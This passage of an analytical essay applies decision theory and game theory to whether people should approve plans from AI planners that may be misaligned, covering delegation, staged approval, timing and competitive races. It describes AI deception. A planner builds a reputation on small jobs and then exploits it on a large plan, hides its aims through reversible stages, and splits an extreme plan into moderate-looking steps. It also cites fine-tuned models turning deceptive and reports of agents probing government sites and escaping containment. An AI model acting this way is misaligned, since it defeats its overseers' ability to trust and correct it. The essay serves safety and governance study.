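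Existing models don't look much like perfect adversaries. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions and tasks at least 30 times each. They divided the models' error into a consistent part, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and a part that varied between attempts. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of error that varied. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

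If they are right, a failing planner would be closer to the random row of the table than to the top two rows. But they tested models from 2025 on tasks with known correct results, and they measured what share of the error was inconsistent, not how much harm it did. They also found that combining several attempts made the errors more consistent, and a developer would very likely do that for an important plan. Even an accident can be a catastrophe if people can carry out the plan only once.

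Other experiments have produced models that do give malicious advice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts how researchers fine-tuned models (gave them further training) to write insecure code, and the models began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively on unrelated subjects. Models trained on secure code did not. Later work suggests that this misalignment is uneven rather than a general turn against the user. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that answers became more harmful the closer a question was to the harmful training data. They found no general internal direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

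*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) adds that models learn the intended task before they develop wider misalignment, so developers can often avoid it by stopping training early. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, slower training removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the performance on the task. The misalignment was stronger in larger models, though, and appeared consistently only in the very largest.

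A planner that went wrong in this way would probably give terrible advice on some subjects and ordinary advice on others, so the worst case is too pessimistic as a forecast of its average behaviour. Assuming the worst case is more reasonable for a single large plan, because the approvers don't know which subjects are affected.

The model covers only one decision, but a planner that hides its aims could behave differently from one decision to the next. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes an adviser with uncertain motives who can build a reputation by being accurate and useful, and may at some point benefit from exploiting it. A misaligned planner of this kind would belong in the last row of the table when given small jobs, but in the first row when given a plan big enough that it no longer needed anyone's trust. Approvers who concluded from its record on small jobs that misaligned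 planners are mostly harmless would wrongly apply the low threshold to the big plan.

### Does anyone know α?

Dworczak and Smolin assume that the decision-maker knows the probability of alignment, α, exactly but knows nothing about what a misaligned adviser would do. This combination is odd for AI planners, because careful people disagree widely about that probability, and developers often describe the risk in words rather than as a number, as Bowman and colleagues did for Anthropic.

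Approvers who have to decide today could use their average estimate of α, just as they could with p. But people who assume the worst about a planner's behaviour may not want to average over their doubts about its alignment. Suppose their estimates before the offer range from 51% to 98%. If they weight the range evenly, the average is about 75%, which is above the 60% threshold, but the lowest estimate is below it. If they can't rule out an α of zero, then to be consistent they would have to ignore every planner, however much evidence they had collected. Worst-case reasoning is therefore useful here only if something keeps approvers from applying it to α as well.

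The objective in *Robust Trust* resembles a rule proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, which also takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he meant it for people with too little evidence to support any probabilities. His weight therefore can't be a probability of alignment. Fudenberg and Liang stay closer to Hurwicz and treat the weight as a preference, a measure of how much the designer cares about the worst case. Their results also have a threshold at one half, since a designer who sets no limits on the information the AI system can use should ignore the system whenever the worst case gets more than half the weight.

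If the weight is a probability, it should go up when a planner passes a good test and down when it offers a plan that an aligned planner would rarely offer. If the weight is a preference, neither result is a reason to change it. Two approvers with the same evidence and different weights could then reach opposite decisions without either having made a mistake, and further testing would not resolve their disagreement.

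## Can the plan be accepted in part, or later?

So far the approvers have had to accept the whole plan or refuse it. In practice they can often act on part of it or put off the decision. Acting on part of a plan changes A and M, the values of acting on advice from an aligned and a misaligned planner. Being able to wait changes R, the value of refusing, because people who refuse a plan today can usually still approve it later.

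### Which decisions can people safely hand over?

People often rely on advisers who don't quite share their aims, as when an investor pays a financial adviser more than she would like because he knows more than she does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it makes sense to rely on an AI system in the same way. Besides alignment, it considers the system's accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which decisions and options open up when it acts in a person's place).

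In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Left to herself she always opens it and gets 2 on average, or 24/12. Bob can first look into a second box, and whatever number he finds there can't be in Alice's. But he also has a private stake. Half the time he gets 4 more than Alice from opening her box, and half the time he gets 3 less. If Alice leaves the choice to Bob, she gets 23/12 on average over the 12 equally likely cases, so she should narrowly keep the decision. (The score printed in the paper omits two of the gains in its own table, which makes Bob look much worse than he is.)

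Without his private stake, Bob would have earned Alice 28/12, so his information adds 4/12 to her payoff and his misalignment subtracts 5/12. The misalignment lowers her payoff only because it is large enough to change his choices. An aligned Bob would leave the box shut only after finding the 8 elsewhere, since the remaining numbers, −5 and 3, average −1. A private bonus of less than 1 for opening the box, or a penalty of less than 1.5, would never change what he did, so Alice would get the full 28/12 even though Bob didn't share her aims.

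A stake that is harmless in one decision can be harmful in another. With a bonus of 0.5 for opening any box, Bob would choose perfectly in the example, but he would also open a box that was certain to leave Alice 0.25 worse off. Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. If Alice is willing to let Bob make every possible decision for her, then once she learns what he believes and wants, she must rank all the options as he does. She must also think one event at least as likely as another whenever he thinks it more likely. If they disagreed about even one pair of options, a decision could offer just those two, and she would lose by leaving it to him. The proof assumes that options can be freely combined to create such a decision.

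Much less agreement is enough for a narrow range of decisions. Suppose Alice must decide whether to buy a ticket worth 1 if it rains. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Bob will say either 60% or 40%, and she is sure that he is underconfident and that it will rain if he says 60% and stay dry if he says 40%. Whatever the ticket's price, she expects to do at least as well by letting Bob decide. At a price of 0.5, she expects to gain 0.25 on average by letting him decide and nothing by deciding alone. They still disagree about the chance of rain, so after hearing "60%" she would pay 0.9 for the ticket and he would refuse.

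The options a planner can reach may matter more than its accuracy or alignment. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but she faces one of three boxes and he faces one of five, including two good ones that she can't reach. She averages 0.67 on her own and 1.90 if he acts for her, so she would gain even if he kept 1 for himself each time.

In the same example, the break-even probability depends on which boxes Bob can open. If Bob were hostile, he would open only the box with a negative average, and Alice would lose 0.33 on average. She should then let him act if she is more than 45% confident that he is aligned. Now add a sixth box that carries a certain loss of 100. An aligned Bob would never open it and a hostile one always would, so the break-even probability rises to 95%. If Alice can lock that box before giving Bob access to the rest, it falls back to 45%.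 Partial approval works best when people can remove the worst options and keep most of the good ones.

### Is a superhuman plan a limited decision?

Approving one plan doesn't mean approving every plan the planner might propose, but plans differ in how many decisions they leave to the planner. Soares's DNA sequence calls for a single act, even if nobody understands it. His laboratory plan hands over every choice that comes up along the way, so approving it is much closer to letting Bob make all of Alice's decisions.

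Even so, the theorem doesn't show that such a plan requires near-perfect alignment, because no laboratory project involves every conceivable decision. The break-even probability still applies. But the approvers can't check the plan the way Alice could in the first example, by listing all 12 cases and seeing whether Bob's stake changed his choices. Nobody can list the cases for the laboratory plan, so nobody can show that a small misalignment would be harmless there. A very capable planner can also affect a very wide range of things, and the approvers may not know that a sixth box exists, let alone how to lock it.

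If the same kind of decision comes up often, people can learn from experience whether to delegate it. Herrmann and colleagues ran simulations in which Alice repeatedly chose whether to let Bob decide and kept track of the results. She tended to settle on the better policy. Herrmann and colleagues add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

### Limiting what the planner knows and how often it acts

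A person can also hand over a decision but restrict how the AI system makes it. In Fudenberg and Liang's model of medical treatment, the designer can fix what share of patients in each group the AI system may treat, and can limit how much its data reveal about who would benefit. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

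Suppose treatment would help four-ninths of a group. If nobody can tell which patients those are, the best policy is to treat no one. Now suppose an AI system with perfect data chooses four-ninths of the group to treat. An aligned system picks exactly the patients who would benefit, for an average gain of 4/9 per member of the group. A misaligned one uses the same data to pick only patients whom treatment would harm, for an average loss of 4/9.

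Capping the number of treatments doesn't improve these odds. If the AI system may treat only half as many people, the possible gain and the possible loss both halve. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted data, a designer who varies only the treatment rate always gives up one unit of best-case gain for each unit of worst-case loss avoided. Approvers who halve a plan's budget because they doubt it may likewise reduce what is at stake without making the plan a better bet.

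Restricting the data does improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the data lets the AI system identify some patients who are certain to benefit, but no set of patients of whom fewer than a third would benefit. The system is allowed to treat one-sixth of the group. An aligned system treats only patients who benefit, for a gain of 1/6. A misaligned system can at worst choose patients of whom a third benefit and two-thirds are harmed, for a loss of 1/18. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, whereas before they were equal.

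If we weight the two cases by the probability of alignment, rather than by preference as Fudenberg and Liang do, the restrictions lower the break-even probability from 50% to 25%. But the restricted design is better than the unrestricted one only when the probability of alignment is below about 58%. Someone who is 90% confident would give up about 60% of the expected benefit by insisting on these restrictions. Limits are most useful to approvers with serious doubts, who should loosen them as their confidence grows.

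The same model shows which cases to hand over first. The three groups in this table differ in how often treatment helps. The last column gives the probability of alignment above which it is worth letting the AI system make at least a few choices, under the tightest limits on its data.

| Age group | Share whom treatment helps | Best policy without AI | Alignment probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
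| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat no one | 10% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everyone | 29% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treat no one | 44% |

Under the tightest limits, a misaligned system can do little worse than choose patients at random. Treating a random patient in the youngest group does an average net harm of only 1/9, because treatment helps nearly as many of them as it harms, while treating a patient who is sure to benefit does a good of 1. In the oldest group, the average net harm of treating a random patient is 0.8. So people should first let the system decide close calls, where a random choice would do little harm, and keep deciding the cases where they already have good reason to choose one way.

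This is sensible advice for a hospital, but harder to apply to a plan that nobody can check. A hospital knows from experience how often a treatment works, and it can choose which parts of a patient's record to share. Nobody has a success rate for nanofactories, and people who ask for a new drug can't withhold the biology that the planner needs to invent it. A planner that knows more science than they do may also work out what they withhold from what they share. Limits on information will probably be more useful for the thousands of routine decisions within a project than for its central design.

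### Handing over some tasks, to the weakest planner that can do them

Greenblatt and Julian Stastny apply similar reasoning to AI safety research in their Redwood Research essay on deferring to AI systems. People can stop well short of the nearly complete handover described earlier. They might rely completely on AI systems for some tasks and check the work on others, which Greenblatt and Stastny expect to be important long before any complete handover. Or, if the systems can be trusted with everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic choices until later systems are wise enough to make them.

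Which tasks people keep matters a great deal. The essay doubts that keeping only the final strategic decisions would noticeably lower the standard of alignment required. That seems right, since people who make those decisions on the planner's advice are still relying on the planner. The essay also warns that companies may find it convenient to defer to AI systems wherever that is profitable and keep building stronger ones, but not to defer on hard safety questions because that sounds frightening. Such a company already takes on most of the risk, but goes without good AI advice on the questions where it could reduce the risk most.

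People can also limit how capable the planner is. Redwood Research recommends deferring only to systems slightly above the minimum capability for the job, and initially to none that think better than top human experts. Weaker systems are less likely to be hiding their aims and are easier to oversee. People also have a somewhat better chance of recovering if something goes wrong, though Redwood doesn't put much hope in that. Using a weaker planner raises both p and M in the break-even formula.

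A weaker planner might still be fast enough to help, because an AI system that thinks no better than an expert might run more than 30 times as fast. If people need several months to prepare a safe handover, it hardly matters whether the system then works 20 or 500 times faster than they do. The first systems can also study whether to hand over to stronger ones, for far longer than people would have time to.

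A more serious problem is that the minimum capability the planner needs may be very high. Judging strategy or philosophy well from little evidence may require a system that learns as efficiently as the best human experts. Such a system could become superhuman in many fields by studying far more than a person can in a lifetime. The weakest planner able to do the job might then already be more capable than its approvers in most ways that matter. Any plan that requires science nobody yet has also needs a very capable planner, because one weak enough for people to check easily would not have produced it.

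### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose that acting on a plan today carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that another month's work would cut the risk to 25%. A rival may act during that month, and its plan carries a 60% risk. Let f be the chance that it does. If the approvers wait, the total risk is

25%(1 − f) + 60%f

This is below 30% when f is below 5/35, or about 14%. In general, if waiting lowers the approvers' own risk from a₀ to a₁ and the rival's risk is b, waiting is safer when

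f < (a₀ − a₁) / (b − a₁)

as long as b is higher than a₁. If it isn't, the approvers lose nothing by letting the rival go first, at least as far as catastrophe is concerned.

The answer depends heavily on how much the month's work reduces the risk and on how large the rival's risk is. If the work cut the risk only from 30% to 29%, the approvers should wait only if the rival had less than about a 3% chance of acting. If the rival's risk were 35% instead of 60%, the original month's work would be worth doing even if the rival had nearly a 50% chance of acting. The formula also assumes that acting first is certain to stop the rival. If the plan can't stop the rival, acting early gives no protection from it, and the approvers should wait.

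The approvers face the same choice again a month later. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of acting in any given month, and a second month's work would lower the approvers' risk from 25% to 22%. The 10% chance exceeds the limit for that month, which is 3/38, or about 8%, so they should wait one month and then act.

Being able to wait also raises the break-even probability. Suppose the same rival is sure to act eventually if the approvers never do. If a good outcome counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, giving up the plan for good is worth 0.4, the chance that the rival's plan turns out well. Waiting a month and then acting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.715. Approvers who are 70% confident in their planner should therefore wait rather than act now, though acting now would still be better than giving up the plan. Comparing acting now only with never acting can make a plan look urgent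 when the real choice is whether to spend another month on it.

These examples assume that the month's work makes the plan safer, for instance because the developers find a fault in the planner and train it out. Testing alone wouldn't lower the 30% on average, since a good result would reduce it and a bad one would raise it. A month spent only on tests is therefore worthwhile only if a bad result would change the decision.

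### Bostrom's models of timing

Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, which gave the 3% break-even probability for launching it now instead of never, is mostly about when to launch. In its models the cost of waiting comes mainly from ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, and not from a rival. People now have a yearly risk of death m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch it falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r as safety research advances. If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live for another

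(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that would follow. The best date is the one that makes the total as large as possible.

The table shows Bostrom's results for a launch that would carry a 50% risk today. The middle column of results discounts future years by 3% a year, and the last adds the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

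| Yearly cut in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years | Launch now |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.5 years |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast progress favour a short wait. If research is slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls, and if it is fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. In the top row, a modest discount rate changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years, and a modest assumption about the quality of life changes it back. The other rows are much more stable, so approvers have more to gain from finding out how fast their safety work is progressing than from arguing about the discount rate.

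A more detailed model separates the time before the system exists from the time after. Once it exists, researchers can study it directly and use it in their work, and Bostrom expects a burst of progress that soon fades. He concludes that the best time to pause is usually after building the system but before using it widely. If the system were available today, the recommended pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, and 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%. These figures are less precise than they look, because he assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and at 25% a year for the following year, and each recommended pause ends exactly when one of those periods does. The general advice to wait when waiting reduces risk fastest is sound, but an approver with different evidence about progress would get different pause lengths.

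In a further version, the initial risk is unknown and researchers run tests as they work. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. The best approach is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than on a fixed date. In one of eight scenarios, testing extends the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both are improvements by the model's standards, because the policy avoids long delays for systems that keep passing. But as Bostrom stresses, the benefit depends on people being willing to act on a bad result.

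The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading has some support, because when the models also let people choose how quickly to build the system, the best choice in many of them is to build it sooner than would otherwise happen. But Bostrom doesn't claim that counting only existing people is the right view overall. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also cares about future generations, provided the delays lower the risk of extinction. Approvers who take that view can still use the models to compare the gains from waiting with its dangers, but they should leave out most ordinary deaths and count mainly the dangers that threaten everyone.

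An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching against such background dangers. Bostrom summarizes its rule as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. In the example above, a month's work raises the chance of success from 70% to 75%, a proportional gain of about 7%. If the danger were a background catastrophe that ended everything, the month would be worth taking only if its chance was below about 7%. The limit was higher with the rival, at 14%, because the rival's plan might turn out well.

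### How much of a lead to spend before handing over

A developer ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to pause for extra precautions and still go first. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause. It needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months at most, and says it is unclear who is ahead. If a pause comes too early and people conclude that it achieved nothing, they may also be less willing to pause again when it would help.

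In an essay, Redwood Research recommends that the developer spend most of its lead preparing and leave some for the AI systems, which will need time after the handover to improve their successors and deal with outside dangers. It guesses that well-prepared systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

In an invented example, a company has a six-month lead. If it hands over to its AI systems at once, there is a 40% chance that they are unfit for the job, and each month of preparation removes three-tenths of the remaining chance. Waiting is also risky because even fit systems may run out of time to deal with outside dangers.

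| Months spent preparing | Chance the systems are unfit | Chance that fit systems run out of time | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% | 59% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 84% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 86% |
| 5 | 7% | 10% | 84% |
| 6 | 5% | 60% | 38% |

Four months of preparation is best, but three or five would be nearly as good. This is fairly reassuring, because Redwood Research expects that nobody will know precisely how much time the systems need. The two bad choices are to hand over immediately and to prepare until no time is left. In the example, a company unsure how long its lead will last should stop preparing a little early, since using up the last month of the lead does far more harm than skipping the fifth month of preparation.

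The developer should use its lead to prepare only for faults that nobody would notice before they did serious harm. For faults that people would notice in time, the essay suggests letting the AI systems start while people carry on with their own work, and then comparing the results. The developer should also be suspicious of its own reasons for delay. According to the essay, companies may put off the handover because it sounds frightening but keep building stronger systems, which would use up the lead and make the eventual handover more dangerous.

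### When partial approval fails

Some plans work only as a whole. Half a bridge is useless, and half a course of antibiotics can be worse than none. Suppose a complete plan is worth 1 if the planner is aligned and −1 if it is misaligned, and refusing is worth 0. Approving the plan breaks even when the probability of alignment is 50%. If half the plan would bring only a tenth of the benefit but half of the harm, the break-even probability rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Approvers who chose half the plan because they were only 60% confident would face an expected loss, whereas the whole plan would have had a positive expected value.

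It can also be dangerous to cut parts out of a plan that nobody fully understands. An aligned planner may have included a wasteful-looking step to prevent an accident later. Approvers can reduce this danger by asking the planner for a smaller plan instead of editing the large one themselves, so that it can redesign the rest around the missing parts. This works if the planner is aligned, but a misaligned planner that expects people to accept only the modest-looking parts can put the harm in those parts. Any rule that accepts moderate advice and discounts extreme advice, including the trust region described earlier, has the same problem if a planner can divide an extreme plan into steps that each look moderate.

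Carrying out a plan in stages helps only if a bad planner gives itself away while people can still stop. Suppose A = 1, M = 0 and R = 0.8, so that the break-even probability for the whole plan is 80%. Now suppose that the first stage does no lasting harm and exposes half of all misaligned planners, after which people can abandon the plan and still get 0.8. Starting the plan is then worth

p + (1 − p)(0.5 × 0.8)

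which is more than 0.8 when p is above 67%. If the first stage exposed nine in ten misaligned planners, the threshold would fall to 29%. If it exposed none, the threshold would stay at 80%, and the approvers would have learned nothing from watching the early stages go well.

A careless planner will probably make visible mistakes early, but one that is hiding its aims can carry out the reversible stages perfectly and wait for the step that people can't undo. Before starting, the approvers should find out where that step comes. Staging gives them no protection if it comes first. If it comes last, they can treat the earlier stages as preparation and make the real decision just before it, when they will know more about the plan but perhaps little more about the planner's aims.

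## What happens when every competitor reasons by relative risk?

In the relative-risk argument, approvers estimate the chance that a rival will act and then respond to it. But the rival is also estimating what the approvers will do. Each side can end up acting mainly because it expects the other to, and both can do worse than if neither had followed the argument.

Suppose two companies have planners that are each 60% likely to be aligned. Each company is slightly biased, and puts its own planner at 70% and the other's at 50%. If nobody acts, things stay as they are, which is worth 0.95 on the scale where an aligned planner's plan is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Whoever acts first stops the other. If a company thinks its rival will act with probability q, acting is worth 0.7 to it and refusing is worth

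0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q

Acting looks better when q is above about 56%. So if both companies expect restraint, they both hold back and get 0.95. If both expect a race, they race, and the winner carries out a plan that is actually worth 0.6. The race is hard to escape because each company is right that the other is about to act.

Most formal work on this problem stems from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams or more hostility between them. Better information can also raise the risk, because teams that know how close the race is can tell when cutting corners would win it.

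### How the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a terrible catastrophe may not make everyone careful. Tan considers two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work people can). The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

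V is the value of the AGI if it is aligned, and π is the probability that it is. S is the follower's share of that value, so the leader keeps 1 − S. I is what the leader has to invest, and D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player. The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D

A misaligned AGI harms both players, whoever deployed it, so both payoffs include the loss (1 − π)D. A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The catastrophe term cancels in that comparison, which leaves

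V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

as long as S is below one half. D has disappeared, so the threshold for deploying is the same however bad the catastrophe would be.

If π = 0.9, D = 100, I = 1 and S = 0, the players race once AGI is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it is worth 5, the leader's expected payoff is 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and the follower's is −10. Both would get 0 if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow, so one of them deploys at an expected loss.

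Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It begins at the threshold above and ends where deploying becomes better for the leader than a world in which nobody deploys:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

In the example, that is 12.2. If D were 1,000, the upper end would be 112 and the lower end would still be 1.1. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy at a loss. This range exists whenever D is above SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). The condition printed in the paper is different and doesn't follow from its own two thresholds. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and any risk of catastrophe is enough for the range to exist.

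The paper also works out what would be best for both players together. Economists call this the social planner's choice, though no AI planner is involved. Adding the two payoffs counts the catastrophe twice, so deployment is worthwhile only when

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

which is 23.3 in the example. If AGI is worth 15, the leader expects a gain of 2.5 and the follower a loss of 10. A leader who fully counted the danger to itself would still deploy too early.

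Holding back doesn't protect a player in Tan's race as it does in nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as the other side also holds back. The harm from a nuclear exchange therefore counts only against striking, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

### What if the rival might hold back?

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, the rival immediately deploys a system just as likely to be aligned. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

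Now suppose that the rival deploys only with probability q if the player waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys. The threshold becomes

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / ((1 − S − qS)π)

With q = 1 this is Tan's threshold, and with q = 0 it is the upper end of the suicide region. The table uses the same example, with S = 0.

| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
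|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival holds back, a catastrophe ten times worse raises the threshold more than fivefold. So Tan's result is correct when deployment is certain, but real competitors can rarely be certain that a rival will deploy.

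Tan assumes that longer safety research makes alignment more likely, but the thresholds compare leading and following at a single moment. If the rival took a little longer to deploy, and its chance of alignment rose from 90% to 92% in the meantime, the threshold would triple from 1.1 to 3.3 because a player who waited would face a smaller risk.

Tan lists equal exposure to the catastrophe as a limitation of the model. This limitation matters less than it seems, because each player compares leading with following for itself, so its own D cancels whatever the other player's D is. D fails to cancel only if a player would lose more from a catastrophe it caused than from one its rival caused. If causing the catastrophe made it 10% worse for the player responsible, the threshold in the example would double. Such an added loss is realistic for a disaster people survive, since courts and voters would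 punish whoever was responsible, but not for extinction.

A difference in safety between the players can make the race worse. A player that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's expects to gain D times the difference by going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the example, a player that believes its system is one percentage point safer expects to gain 100 × 0.01, or 1. This cancels the cost of the investment, so the player would be willing to deploy even an AGI with no economic value.

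This is the relative-risk argument. The premium grows with D, so the players who fear catastrophe most can be the quickest to act. At most one of the two can be right about having the safer system.

### Sharing the prize and charging for the risk

According to Tan, voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. The paper proposes two ways to change the payoffs.

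Players could agree in advance to share the gains from AGI, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pass on part of its profits. The share that closes the suicide region completely is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example it is 10/21, or 47.6%.

| Follower's share | Players race above | Deploying beats nobody deploying above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 13.6 |
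| 25% | 2.2 | 16.3 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 | 23.3 |

A windfall clause that gave the loser a tenth of the gains would barely help, because the race stays dangerous until the loser gets nearly half. This also weakens the objection that AI is not a winner-takes-all business, since in this example companies would still race too early if the second company got 40% of the gains.

Making a promise to share credible is harder than choosing the percentage. A state that expects AGI to give its rival overwhelming military power has little reason to think the rival will keep sharing afterwards. Sharing exactly half would also leave neither player wanting to go first, even with a perfectly safe system, because the leader would pay for the investment and get nothing extra for it.

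The other remedy is a penalty that falls only on the leader. Because the follower doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel. If the leader pays P when its system turns out to be misaligned, the winner-takes-all threshold rises to

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

This matches the best threshold for both players together when P = 2D. With two players, 2D is the total harm, so the leader pays for all of it.

A penalty of twice the cost of global ruin would be too large for anyone to pay, and nobody could collect it after extinction. Tan admits the first problem but points out that smaller penalties still help. In the example, a penalty of 20 would triple the threshold. To deal with the second problem, the leader would deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed.

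A deposit of this kind could be much smaller than the one given by the formula. Under the formula, the leader loses the deposit only when the system is misaligned, which is 10% of the time in the example. A penalty for every uncertified deployment would need to be only 2(1 − π)D, or 20 instead of 200. But someone has to decide which systems to certify. If the certifier can't tell an aligned system from a misaligned one that behaves well in tests, the leader gets the certificate and keeps the deposit in both cases.

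Tan also considers letting the players monitor each other. A leader that can see its rival is years behind can take its time. But a trailing player that can see the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. This resembles the 2016 finding that better information can increase the danger. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize, so that the trailing player has less to lose.

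### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, start from this game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They are more hopeful than Tan, concluding that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The dilemma then becomes what Tan describes as a coordination game, in which each player is willing to hold back if the other does.

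The two companies from the beginning of this section were in a coordination game, because acting was worth 0.7 and mutual restraint 0.95. Now suppose that winning with an aligned planner is worth an extra 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98, so each company acts even if it is sure that the other won't. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth only 0.72 to each of them, which is less than the 0.95 from mutual restraint, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma.

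If a catastrophe is worth −1 instead of 0, the value of acting falls to 0.68 and restraint is stable again, as in the RAND model. But if the rival is going to act anyway, which is Tan's case, refusing is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the company still does better by acting. The two papers therefore agree more than they appear to, since a worse catastrophe makes a promise of restraint easier to keep but doesn't help a player who is sure the rival has already broken it.

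Tan says the RAND model describes the choice before a race starts, when the players can still decide whether to cooperate. In practice, that stage is not so clearly separate from the race itself. Competitors make many decisions during a race, and each decision gives the others some evidence about what that competitor will do next.

Karnofsky doubts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that many developers wouldn't want to slow down even if everyone else did. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a developer who is 99% confident in its own planner would prefer to race, since acting is worth 0.99 to it and restraint only 0.95.

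If Karnofsky is right, a careful developer that acts because of such a rival has not helped to create the race it fears, because the rival would have acted anyway. But an offer of mutual restraint would achieve nothing, since the rival doesn't want it. If evidence of danger lowered the rival's confidence from 99% to 90%, though, it would prefer mutual restraint, and an agreement would become possible.

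Karnofsky's description fits the leading companies less well than it did in 2025. By September 2026, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) says that all the frontier companies had joined in a letter about "pacing" development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. It adds that agreement may be hard to reach.

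These statements are easy to make, and a company that wants its competitors to slow down has good reason to sign a letter about it. Still, a company that wanted to race in all circumstances would have less reason to propose a joint pause. Antitrust law may also make a joint pause difficult. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Altman's support for a slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so companies that want to slow down together may need the government's permission.

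### Company rules that depend on competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examines relative-risk reasoning in companies' safety frameworks. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their own models' risk with that of competitors' models.

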